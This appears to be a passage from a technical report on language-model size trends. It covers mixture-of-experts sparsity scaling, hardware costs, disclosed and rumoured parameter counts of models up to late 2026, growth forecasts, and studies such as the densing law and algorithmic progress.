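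Abnar and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained models at seven levels of sparsity, from dense to 98% of experts idle, with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget they varied the model's size and fitted a surface to the losses, much as DeepMind had fitted curves in 2022. As sparsity rose, the loss fell steadily, and the best model for a given budget had more total parameters but fewer active ones, which left compute for training on more tokens.

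The result changes if the total size is fixed, for example because memory is limited. More sparsity then means fewer active parameters, and past some point the model does too little computation per token. In these experiments, models with up to about 500 million parameters usually did best when dense, while larger ones did best with some sparsity. With a bigger training budget, the best model of a given total size used more of its parameters for each token.

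*Kimi K2* measures the saving by comparing the compute that small models needed to reach a loss of 1.5. Each model used eight experts per layer at a time, and the total number of experts varied while the active parameters stayed fixed.

| Experts per chosen expert | Compute to reach the same loss, compared with a ratio of 48 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.69 times |
| 16 | 1.39 times |
| 32 | 1.15 times |
| 48 | 1 |

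Doubling the ratio of total experts to chosen experts from 8 to 16 cut the required compute by about 18%, and doubling it again to 32 cut compute by about the same percentage. Each doubling also nearly doubles the memory the model needs. The team found that loss was still falling at a ratio of 64, but settled on 48 because greater sparsity made the computing infrastructure more complex.

Total parameters matter much less than active ones. Using six times as many experts gives a model almost six times as many parameters, but it helped only as much as a 1.69-fold increase in compute would have.

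Moonshot AI reports a much larger gain for its next model, Kimi K3, with an "overall scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2 (Kimi, 2026). But that figure combines the effects of greater sparsity, new forms of attention, better data and changes to training. The ratio of total experts to chosen experts rose only from 48 to 56. If the trend in the table continued, that increase would save about 4% of the compute, so nearly all of the improvement must come from the other changes.

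Researchers had earlier doubted that sparsity would help large models. In 2022, Clark and others found that its advantage shrank as models grew. According to Abnar and colleagues, later researchers attributed this partly to Clark's team training every model on the same number of tokens. When researchers trained larger models for longer and divided the experts into smaller ones, sparse models beat dense ones at every compute budget.

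How the benefit of sparsity changes with scale is still partly unknown. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives the same exponents for sparse models as for dense ones if model size is measured in active parameters. Adding experts mainly changes the constants in the law. On this account, a sparser model has a lower loss for a given amount of compute, but its loss does not fall faster as compute grows. To keep gaining from sparsity, a developer would have to keep adding experts.

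### More text for each active parameter

Sparsity also raises the best number of training tokens per active parameter. Suppose a sparse model performs as well as a dense model with m times its active parameters. If the dense model needs 20 tokens per parameter, the sparse model needs the same text, which is 20m tokens per active parameter. It needs 1/m of the dense model's compute, because it uses 1/m as many parameters for each token. The compute saving and the best ratio therefore rise by the same factor. By this simplified reasoning, going from 8 to 48 experts per chosen expert should raise the best ratio about 1.7-fold.

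Experiments by Wan and colleagues suggest a similar size of effect. They trained more than 670 sparse models with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, most with 12 to 30 times as many total as active parameters. Their fitted rules for the best compute per token, M, and the best number of tokens, D, are

M = 0.0437 × C^0.544 and D = 22.9 × C^0.456.

At 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, these give about 51 billion tokens and 5.9 billion operations per token. Since each active parameter needs at least six operations per token, the model can have at most 990 million active parameters. The best ratio is therefore at least 51 tokens per active parameter, about two and a half times the usual figure for dense models. The exponents are close to one half, so the 2022 rule of increasing model size and training text at the same rate still roughly holds for sparse models.

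Tokens per parameter is an ambiguous measure of overtraining for these models. Kimi K2 trained on 475 tokens per active parameter but only 15 per total parameter. The rule for dense models is 20, so the first ratio suggests extreme overtraining and the second suggests too little text. If the best ratio for such a model is somewhere around 50 or 60 tokens per active parameter, Kimi K2 is overtrained about eightfold, but this estimate is rough because it extends results from small models to a run with 10,000 times as much compute.

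Even compute per token does not determine a sparse model's size. Wan and colleagues compared three designs that needed almost the same compute per token but ranged from 5.3 billion to 10 billion total parameters. They found that the range of near-optimal designs widened as budgets grew. A developer can therefore choose a total size that suits the available hardware and lose little, which makes total parameter counts harder to forecast from a scaling law.

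### Memory and communication

Idle parameters require no computation, but they still take up memory. Kimi K3 stores most of its parameters in 4 bits each, according to its model card. At half a byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A dense model with 104 billion parameters would need 52 gigabytes at the same precision and could fit on one of these GPUs.

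Sparse models also need many simultaneous users to run efficiently. Much of the time spent generating text goes to reading parameters from memory, so a chip saves time by using each parameter for several tokens at once. When a dense model processes one token from each of 100 users together, every parameter it reads serves all 100. Kimi K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, so an expert receives fewer than two of the 100 tokens on average. If the router spreads tokens evenly, the chips still have to read more than four-fifths of the experts. The Kimi team recommends running the model on 64 or more closely connected chips.

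During training, developers spread the experts over many chips, a method called expert parallelism. After the router picks experts for each token, the chips send the token to wherever those experts are, then send the results back. Each layer with experts therefore needs two exchanges among the chips in the forward pass, or 184 for the 92 such layers in Kimi K3. A chip with popular experts receives more tokens and finishes later, and the others wait for it. Li describes how DeepSeek reduced traffic between chips in an earlier model by restricting each token to experts on a small number of chips.

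The computation also becomes less efficient. GPUs work best on large matrix multiplications, but a router divides a batch of tokens into many small groups. If a chip processes 8,192 tokens and sends each to 2 of 96 experts, each expert receives about 171 tokens on average, whereas a dense layer would process all 8,192 in one operation.

### The best model for a given cluster

A count of arithmetic operations leaves out these costs, so the design that looks best for a fixed number of operations may be a poor choice for a real cluster. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, measured the difference at Amazon. They trained about 150 sparse models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters and fitted a scaling law to the results. They then combined this law with a model, based on timings of real chips, that predicts how fast a given design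 will train.

With a fixed number of operations, the sparsest design always had the lowest predicted loss, up to the limit of their data at about 67 times as many total as active parameters. But developers rent or own chips for a certain number of days, and how many useful operations they get from those days depends on the design:

useful compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization.

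Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model requires. On 512 GPUs, the sparsest design had lower utilization than the least sparse one, taking 1.7 times as long per operation. Dividing the experts into smaller ones had a similar effect. It lowered the loss up to a point but added communication.

When the researchers fixed the hardware and the time, the best sparsity was no longer at its upper limit. For 32 GPUs running for five days, the design they selected this way had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the design selected by counting operations alone. For 256 GPUs running for 20 days, the predicted best design had 14.5 billion active parameters, about 23 times as many total parameters, and 98 training tokens per active parameter. It would use only 12% of the chips' peak speed, compared with the 40% to 60% typical when training dense models. A less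 sparse design would have performed more than 1.5 times as many useful operations in the same time but ended with a higher loss.

Across the budgets Sarkar and colleagues examined, the best designs had roughly 12 to 27 times as many total as active parameters, with no steady trend towards greater sparsity on larger clusters. The models in the table above have ratios of 16 to 33, so developers working independently have arrived at similar numbers. The range depends on the chips, the network and the software, and Sarkar and colleagues studied only one type of cluster.

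They also trained four of their candidate designs, with up to 250 billion total parameters. Their model had correctly predicted which designs would run faster. The design with the smallest experts led at first when they compared losses at equal numbers of operations, but another design overtook it much sooner when they compared at equal hardware time. This supports the general argument but is weak evidence for the particular sparsity range, because the design that overtook it was slightly sparser and differed mainly in having larger experts.

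### Repeated text

Sparse models need more tokens per active parameter than dense models and gain less from repeated text. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense and sparse models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters. The largest sparse model had 8.5 billion total parameters. In the main experiments, every model trained on 20 tokens per active parameter, but the researchers varied how many of those tokens were distinct, so a model trained on the same text eight times had an eighth as much distinct text.

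| Passes through the same text | Dense models | Sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | higher loss than sparse models | lower loss than dense models |
| 4 | little change | noticeably worse than without repetition |
| 8 | slightly worse than without repetition | worse, but still ahead of dense models |
| 16 | further decline | still ahead in the main experiments |
| 32 | now ahead of sparse models | behind dense models |

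The damage depended on total parameters. A dense model with 200 million parameters declined at a rate between those of two sparse models with 158 million and 244 million total parameters, both of which had 80 million active parameters. The pattern was much the same for web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles, and with four times as many training tokens. The researchers found that the routers' assignments of text to experts stabilize early in training. Each expert then receives the same small share of the text on every pass, which probably makes that text easier to memorize.

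Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the problem. With strong dropout, sparse models beat dense ones even after 64 passes. No method matched the results of training on entirely new text.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers did not test whether the same limits apply to models with trillions of parameters. Because the damage depends on the total parameter count, the limits could be tighter for larger models. The 2023 experiments that found little harm in a few repetitions used dense models, so their results may be too optimistic for the sparse models developers now build.

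An alternative to repeating text is to rewrite it. The developers of Kimi K2 tested this on an early version of their model, using a set of short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes through the original encyclopedia text, and 28.9% after a single pass through ten rewritten versions. The developers also used the method on other large collections, but rewrote each at most twice, and they warned that rewriting can introduce factual errors.

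## How large the biggest models have been since 2022

PaLM, Google's dense model from April 2022, uses all 540 billion of its parameters for each token, more than any later model in the table below. Total parameter counts fell after GPT-4 and didn't pass its reported size until 2026, when several Chinese companies built sparse models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

The record has large gaps because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of their leading models. In the table, "disclosed" means the developer published the figure, "reported" means it comes from the press or a leak, and "estimated" means outsiders calculated it.

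| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion | disclosed |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | about 270 billion | total reported, active estimated |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 200 billion | – | estimated |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | about 400 billion | – | estimated |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | disclosed |
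| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | disclosed |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025, preview | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | disclosed |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | disclosed |
| ERNIE 5.0 | February 2026 | 2.4 trillion | under 72 billion | total reported, active estimated |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | disclosed |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | disclosed |
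| Qwen3.8 | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | – | disclosed |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | disclosed |
| MiniMax M4 | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | disclosed |

### Sizes inferred from price and speed

Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in December 2024 from how fast the models generated text and how much the companies charged for it. Smaller models are faster and cheaper to run, so speed and price are clues to size.

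| Model | Output tokens per second for one user | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Erdil started from the leaked total of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 and modeled the cost of running GPT-4, and smaller copies of it, on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. He plotted cost per token against speed for each size. To comfortably generate more than 100 tokens per second and still make a profit at $10, OpenAI would need a model about an eighth the size of GPT-4. Erdil therefore estimated that GPT-4o had roughly 200 billion parameters, but said this could easily be off by a factor of two.

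Erdil's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is rougher. At 60 tokens per second and $15 per million tokens, a very efficient operator might just break even on a model as large as GPT-4. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above its costs, which points to a smaller model. He also noticed that Sonnet hardly slowed down on texts of 100,000 tokens. He called 400 billion parameters a reasonable guess and gave no margin of error.

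Both estimates rely on the leaked size of GPT-4 and assume that the newer models resemble a smaller GPT-4. If GPT-4o is sparser than GPT-4, it could have more total parameters than estimated at the same running cost. OpenAI could also have gained speed by storing parameters in fewer bits. The general conclusion that models had shrunk is more reliable than the individual estimates, because open models had shrunk too. The two best open models at the time, according to one index of test results, were dense models with 123 billion and 70 billion parameters, and both scored better overall than the original GPT-4.

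Model size grew tenfold in the two years and nine months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If that rate had continued, the largest model would have had about 8 trillion parameters when Erdil wrote, some 20 times his estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Two large models in 2025

Two developers tried much larger models in early 2025, and neither effort went well. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April while still training it, but did not release it that year.

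OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its size. Many people found it disappointing, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Josh You of Epoch AI believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model.

GPT-5 followed that summer. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, a pattern that would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP. By You's estimate, such a run would have needed at least 200,000 chips, and probably about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less compute in its main training run than GPT-4.5 did.

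That does not show that GPT-5 is a smaller model, because OpenAI could instead have trained it on fewer tokens or made it sparser.

### The return to growth in 2026

Chinese developers account for most of the growth in published parameter counts. Chang (2026) reports in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that Alibaba was among the first Chinese developers to pass a trillion parameters, with a preview of Qwen3-Max in September 2025. DeepSeek followed in April 2026 with V4.

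Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 was larger than DeepSeek V4-Pro and the reported size of GPT-4. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that activates less than 3% of its parameters at a time. The exact total of 2.4 trillion comes from an article in the Chinese newspaper 新京报, *月之暗面发布2.8万亿参数模型Kimi K3* (2026). Together, these figures imply fewer than 72 billion active parameters.

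Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July, with 2.78 trillion parameters by Kimi's exact count. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) attributes the claim in its title to the company. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper that examined the released files, also calls K3 the largest open release up to then. Moonshot did not publish the number of training tokens, so outsiders cannot calculate the training compute.

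Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model within days of K3 and launched it in early August, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches next-gen Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). In Europe, Mistral trained its trillion-parameter Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026).

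K3 may no longer be the largest open model. In November, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态！累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 人民日报, calls it the world's largest open model but doesn't give its size.

Several developers have larger models in training or in planning:

- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, according to people with knowledge of the matter whom the Financial Times cited in August. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026) relays the report. A day earlier, the Chinese outlet LatePost had described a model of more than 5 trillion parameters that ByteDance was still discussing.
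- DeepSeek is training a model with about 2 trillion parameters and plans one with 8 trillion, according to a report by The Information that Huxiu summarizes.
- Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said publicly in September that the company's next generation would have 5 to 10 trillion.
- Elon Musk is counting on 6 trillion parameters for Grok 5, whose delay ITBear's *Grok 5延迟发布，马斯克押注6万亿参数与规模定律* (2026) reported in December.

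Reports of this kind can turn out to be accurate. In July, *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that MiniMax planned a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, about six times as many as its existing flagship, and might release it as early as the third quarter. MiniMax released M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters, on December 3 (DoNews, *MiniMax发布M4大模型*, 2026). The reported size was right, but the release came just over two months after the third quarter ended. A 10-trillion-parameter model would be a larger step from existing models, however, and developers can shrink or abandon such a project, as the fate of Behemoth suggests.

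### What the rumors about closed models are worth

The most widely repeated parameter count for a closed model is 8 trillion, for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Huxiu traces it to an industry estimate that the Financial Times cited. Many more articles then repeated the estimate as a comparison for ByteDance's planned model, without adding new evidence. Chang wrote only that Mythos and its sibling Fable were estimated to have "trillions of parameters."

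The evidence for GPT-6's size is weaker still. Huxiu attributes the estimate of 10 trillion parameters for OpenAI's Astra to talk in online communities. *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, repeats 10 trillion as a rumor about GPT-6 and puts GPT-5.6 at 3 to 5 trillion.

That article gets checkable facts wrong. It lists Qwen3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters, although Alibaba's figure is 2.4 trillion, and in one place it credits Mythos 5 to OpenAI. It also says Astra has fewer than 10 trillion parameters but uses 10 trillion for GPT-6, and OpenAI later released the two as one model, GPT-6 Astra.

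Fable 5 is also rumored to have 5 trillion parameters, but this figure has no identifiable source and is hard to reconcile with the 8 trillion rumored for Mythos 5. Anthropic describes their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. It has not said whether this is also true of the original pair, but if it is, the two have the same number of parameters and at least one of the rumors is wrong. 钛媒体 calls Fable 5 a restricted version of Mythos 5, which could mean either the same model with restrictions or a smaller model.

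Sizes of 8 or 10 trillion parameters are plausible for sparse models in 2026. 钛媒体 gives an example of a model with 10 trillion total parameters, 1 trillion active ones and 15 trillion training tokens. Training it would take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times as much as GPT-4 and less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Fifteen trillion tokens is very little text for a model that large, but even with eight times as much, the run would take only about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company could therefore train a model of the rumored size, which is weak evidence that one did. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the sizes of closed models from the facts they can recall.

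### Erdil's two forecasts

In the same December 2024 article, Erdil gave a probability of about 80% that most next-generation models, meaning those corresponding to GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He expected these models in the first half of 2025.

Nobody can check this forecast properly, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose those sizes. The available evidence is mostly against it. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were well below 1.8 trillion parameters, Meta did not release Behemoth, and OpenAI cut back its training compute for GPT-5. He was right that models would stop shrinking. Four of the six models from 2026 in the first table have more total parameters than GPT-4 reportedly had, though they came about a year later than he expected. None of those with a known or estimated active count has close to GPT-4's 270 billion active parameters.

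Erdil also estimated a probability of about 60% that model sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the next generation appeared. That period ends around mid-2028. Whether the forecast proves correct depends on the starting size, which he expected to be about that of GPT-4 or slightly more. Tenfold growth from there would mean at least 18 trillion parameters, more than even the largest models now planned. But if the starting point is DeepSeek-V3, the largest open model in the table when the period began, tenfold growth would mean only 6.7 trillion, which the next models from ByteDance, DeepSeek or Alibaba could exceed.

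His reasoning about much larger models has held up so far. He calculated that a company could already have served a model with around 100 trillion parameters, 50 times the size of GPT-4, at 10 to 20 tokens per second. It would have had to charge about $3,000 per million output tokens, 300 times the price of GPT-4o. At that price, using the model would cost nearly as much as hiring a person for the same task. He guessed, with little confidence, that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters and long reasoning would win instead. Every 2026 flagship in the table is in that size range.

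### The distance from the tenfold line

If the largest model had grown tenfold every year after Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021, it would have reached 30,000 trillion parameters by July 2026. Kimi K3, the largest open model at that time, had 2.78 trillion, so the extrapolation was about 11,000 times too high. Growth of 2.2-fold a year, the slower rate of dense models after GPT-3, would have led to 22 trillion, about eight times as many as Kimi K3 had.

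The measured growth rate depends on which models and which counts go into it.

| From | To | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion | Kimi K3, 2.78 trillion total | 1.4-fold growth |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion | Kimi K3, 104 billion active | 29% decline |
| M6-10T, 10 trillion total | Kimi K3, 2.78 trillion total | 24% decline |
| GPT-4, 1.8 trillion total, reported | Kimi K3, 2.78 trillion total | 14% growth |
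| Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K3, 2.78 trillion total | 2.6-fold growth |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion | a rumored 10-trillion model, December 2026 | 1.8-fold growth |

The first two rows give opposite results because K3 is sparse. The third compares two sparse models, but M6-10T is a poor baseline. According to 钛媒体, Alibaba trained it in ten days on 512 chips with about 1% of the energy used for GPT-3, and its abilities were very limited. Alibaba could fit 10 trillion parameters into a training run, but it could not yet train them nearly enough to make the model useful.

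The switch to sparse models accounts for much of the 2.6-fold growth rate since mid-2024, because K3 uses only about a quarter as many parameters per token as Llama 3.1 405B.

In spring 2026, the research firm Omdia published a much lower rate of about 5% a year for frontier models since 2021, after more than hundredfold growth between 2019 and 2021, according to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*. Growth of 5% a year from Megatron-Turing NLG's size would give about 660 billion parameters by spring 2026, less than half as many as DeepSeek V4-Pro has.

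Omdia's rate makes more sense if the series starts with a sparse model. Parameter counts grew about 7% a year from Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters in June 2021, to ERNIE 5.0 in February 2026. This comparison leaves out the dense models of 2021 and the shrinkage after GPT-4. Omdia attributes the slowdown largely to agents, which improve their results by using software tools instead of larger models. Such agents did not yet exist in 2021, so they cannot explain why growth slowed then. Within months of Omdia's analysis, Moonshot and Alibaba had also released models well above the 5% line.

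### A forecast from chip memory

A forecast published online in 2026 predicts that the largest models will grow rapidly again, from 10 trillion total parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028. It first estimates how large a model can be before it generates text too slowly, then how large a model the available training compute can support.

The speed limit comes from reading memory, which holds the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far. The forecast assumes that each takes up half of the memory, and that a model too big for one rack of chips can spread over several, which work on each token in turn. If a chip needs time t to read its whole memory and the model fills n racks, one pass takes

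n × t/2 + t/2 = (n + 1) × t/2.

The first term covers the parameters on all the racks, and the second covers the stored text. The target speed is 80 tokens per second for each user, so if drafting techniques yield three tokens per pass, each pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. Nvidia's GB200 chips read their memory in about 24 milliseconds, so a pass takes 36 milliseconds with two racks and 48 with three, which makes two racks the maximum. Each rack has about 14 terabytes of memory, and at half a byte per parameter, the two can hold a model with about 27 trillion parameters.

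The predicted sizes are lower than these limits because training compute is scarcer than memory. The forecast uses the 6ND formula to calculate the number of active parameters, assuming 120 tokens per active parameter at a sparsity of 8 and 240 at a sparsity of 30.

| Year | Training compute | Active parameters | Sparsity | Total parameters | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.3 trillion | 8 | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion |
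| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.8 trillion | 8 | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7.9 trillion | 30 | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 22 trillion | 30 | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 26 trillion | 30 | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion |

From 2027 on, the recommended amount of text exceeds the 200 trillion distinct tokens that the forecast assumes a developer can collect. The forecast makes up for the shortage equally by repeating the text and enlarging the model. In 2028, the best model would need 4.5 times the available text, so the forecast instead uses a model with 2.1 times as many active parameters, trained on the text 2.1 times.

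Most of the jump between 2026 and 2028 comes from these assumptions. With 15 times as much compute and the higher ratio of tokens to parameters, the best model has only about 2.8 times as many active parameters. The text shortage doubles that, and the change in sparsity multiplies the total by almost four. With the same compute but a sparsity of 8, the method gives about 75 trillion parameters in 2028. With enough text, it gives about 110 trillion at a sparsity of 30 and only 42 trillion at a sparsity of 8.

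A sparsity of 30 is within the range that developers already use, but the forecaster acknowledged to readers that higher sparsity helps less when text is scarce. One critic thought the leading companies might have far more than 200 trillion tokens of data, and wanted to replace the fixed ratio with the Farseer formula of Li and colleagues, under which larger training budgets favor more text per parameter. The forecaster objected that Farseer extrapolates from experiments of no more than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Videau and colleagues' reanalysis of the same data also gives reason to doubt the formula.

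The forecast for 2028 also depends on new hardware, because a model with 240 trillion parameters would need Nvidia's planned Kyber racks. The preceding generation is limited to 83 trillion at the target speed. A developer could exceed that limit somewhat by accepting slower text generation or spreading experts across racks, at a higher cost per token. One reader cited a report that Nvidia had delayed Kyber again.

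The newer forecast suggests a price of $165 per million output tokens for the 240-trillion-parameter model, far below the $3,000 Erdil estimated for a model less than half as large. Erdil scaled up GPT-4 and assumed 2024 chips. At GPT-4's sparsity, his model would have had about 13 trillion active parameters. The model in the newer forecast has 7.9 trillion and runs on chips two generations later.

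No published model comes close to even the forecast's 2026 figures. Kimi K3 has about a twelfth of the predicted active parameters and just over a quarter of the predicted total. The forecast is for the largest models of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which do not disclose sizes. If the prediction for 2028 is right, the size of the largest model will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since Megatron-Turing NLG, and language models will have passed 100 trillion parameters about five years after the date on Nvidia's slide.

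## What parameter counts still say about capability

Published parameter counts have started to grow again, but a larger model is not necessarily better. The model size needed to reach a given score on tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen quickly. Recall of obscure facts is the main exception, because it still depends closely on parameter count.

### LLaMA-13B against GPT-3

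In the best-known case of a small model beating a much larger one, Meta's LLaMA-13B did better than GPT-3 on most of the tests in Meta's February 2023 comparison. LLaMA-13B has 13 billion parameters, about a thirteenth as many as GPT-3.

| Test | LLaMA-13B | GPT-3 (175B) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.9% | 43.9% |
| BoolQ | 78.1% | 60.5% |
| Winogrande | 73.0% | 70.2% |
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 78.9% |
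| Natural Questions, with 64 examples | 31.9% | 29.9% |
| PIQA | 80.1% | 81.0% |

Meta trained LLaMA-13B on 1 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. But the extra text cannot fully explain the model's performance, because its training took only a quarter of GPT-3's compute. The 2022 loss formula with the corrected constants predicts that it would be slightly worse than GPT-3, with an avoidable loss of 0.23 instead of 0.19. Cleaner text and better training methods, which parameter count and training compute do not measure, probably made up the difference.

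### The densing law

Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest turned comparisons of this kind into a trend. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters.

A model's effective parameter count is the size at which a reference model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, would get the same test scores. A model with a density of 2 therefore does as well as a reference model twice its size.

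To find the effective size, the researchers linked parameter count to test scores in two steps. They first trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula relating parameter count to the loss on worked answers to the test questions. Models this small mostly guess at random on such tests, so their scores are of little use. The researchers therefore used larger, fully trained models to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to score. To rate any other model, they worked backwards from its score to a loss and from the loss to a size.

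Sun Maosong's team rated 29 open models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first LLaMA models had densities below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3 4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density doubled roughly every 3.3 months. A later version of the study covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls about elevenfold a year, slightly faster than the largest models were once expected to grow.

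One weakness is that density rises even when developers only train on more text. In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a forum post mostly about a different study, researchers signing as Benjamin and Lawrence ask whether the law just reflects more compute going into small models. The corrected loss formula suggests that it partly does. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens should match one with about 23 billion trained on 1 trillion, which gives it a density of 2.9 without any improvement in method.

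However, more text does not explain the low starting point. Meta trained the smaller LLaMA models on 1 trillion tokens, as many as the reference model, and their densities were still below 0.1. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in text accounts for perhaps a third of the rise in density from 0.1 to 3.

The reference model is extrapolated from small models, the largest of which was trained on at most 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the amount the definition assumes. All the small models used the training text of MiniCPM-3 4B, the researchers' own model and one of the two densest. Xiao and colleagues also concede that some developers add material resembling the tests to their training text, which inflates scores. The trend line follows only the densest model at each date, so typical models may have improved more slowly.

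Even on these tests, size still helped among the highest-scoring models. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the best open models in the study, although several smaller models had higher densities. The law describes how few parameters a developer needs to match an existing score, but a developer who wants a higher score may still need a larger model.

### Better methods and more compute

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured progress in compute instead of size. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on Wikipedia articles or on a standard collection of news text. They then put the date into the 2022 loss formula by replacing N and D with

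N_eff = N × e^(gt) and D_eff = D × e^(ht),

where t is the number of years since a starting date and g and h are fitted rates. As methods improve, a model of fixed size trained on a fixed amount of text performs like a larger model trained on more text. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up to the growth in "effective compute" that comes from better methods alone.

By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The halving time is very uncertain, with an interval of 5 to 14 months in the first version of the paper and 2 to 22 months in the conference version.

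Projected from 2014 to 2023, the central rate gives a 22,000-fold saving in compute, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues concluded that larger amounts of training compute accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. They cautioned that they had not directly observed a saving of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let extremely small models match much larger ones.

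The steady rate may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the savings depend on compute, and that at 10¹⁶ FLOP they could be as low as 20-fold. At 2023 compute budgets, 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with Transformers. Most of the rest came from replacing the 2020 rule for dividing compute with the 2022 rule. If that is right, the 2022 rule not only broke the parameter trend but was also one of the few large improvements in method. Ho and colleagues estimated that this rule reduced the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of 2 to 4.

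The densing law implies much faster progress than these estimates. Suppose the compute needed for a given loss falls 2.8-fold a year and developers raise tokens per parameter 3.1-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for open models. The size needed would then fall each year by a factor of at most the square root of 2.8 × 3.1, or about three, compared with eleven under the densing law. The two studies cover different years, so methods may have improved faster after 2023. But test scores can also rise faster than loss falls, especially when developers choose training text with the tests in mind.

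### Recall of obscure facts

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, looked for an ability that better training could not give a smaller model. A model can learn one method of addition and apply it to every sum, but it has to store each university's founding year separately. Storing these facts takes parameters, and Benjamin and Lawrence cite estimates of roughly 1.4 to 3.6 bits of memorized information per parameter.

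Li published *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* in April 2026 and later revised it. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, defined using six models of increasing capability. Each question belongs to the level of the first model that can answer it, and the top level contains questions that none of the six could answer. An easy question is what the capital of Norway is, and a very hard one is which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill.

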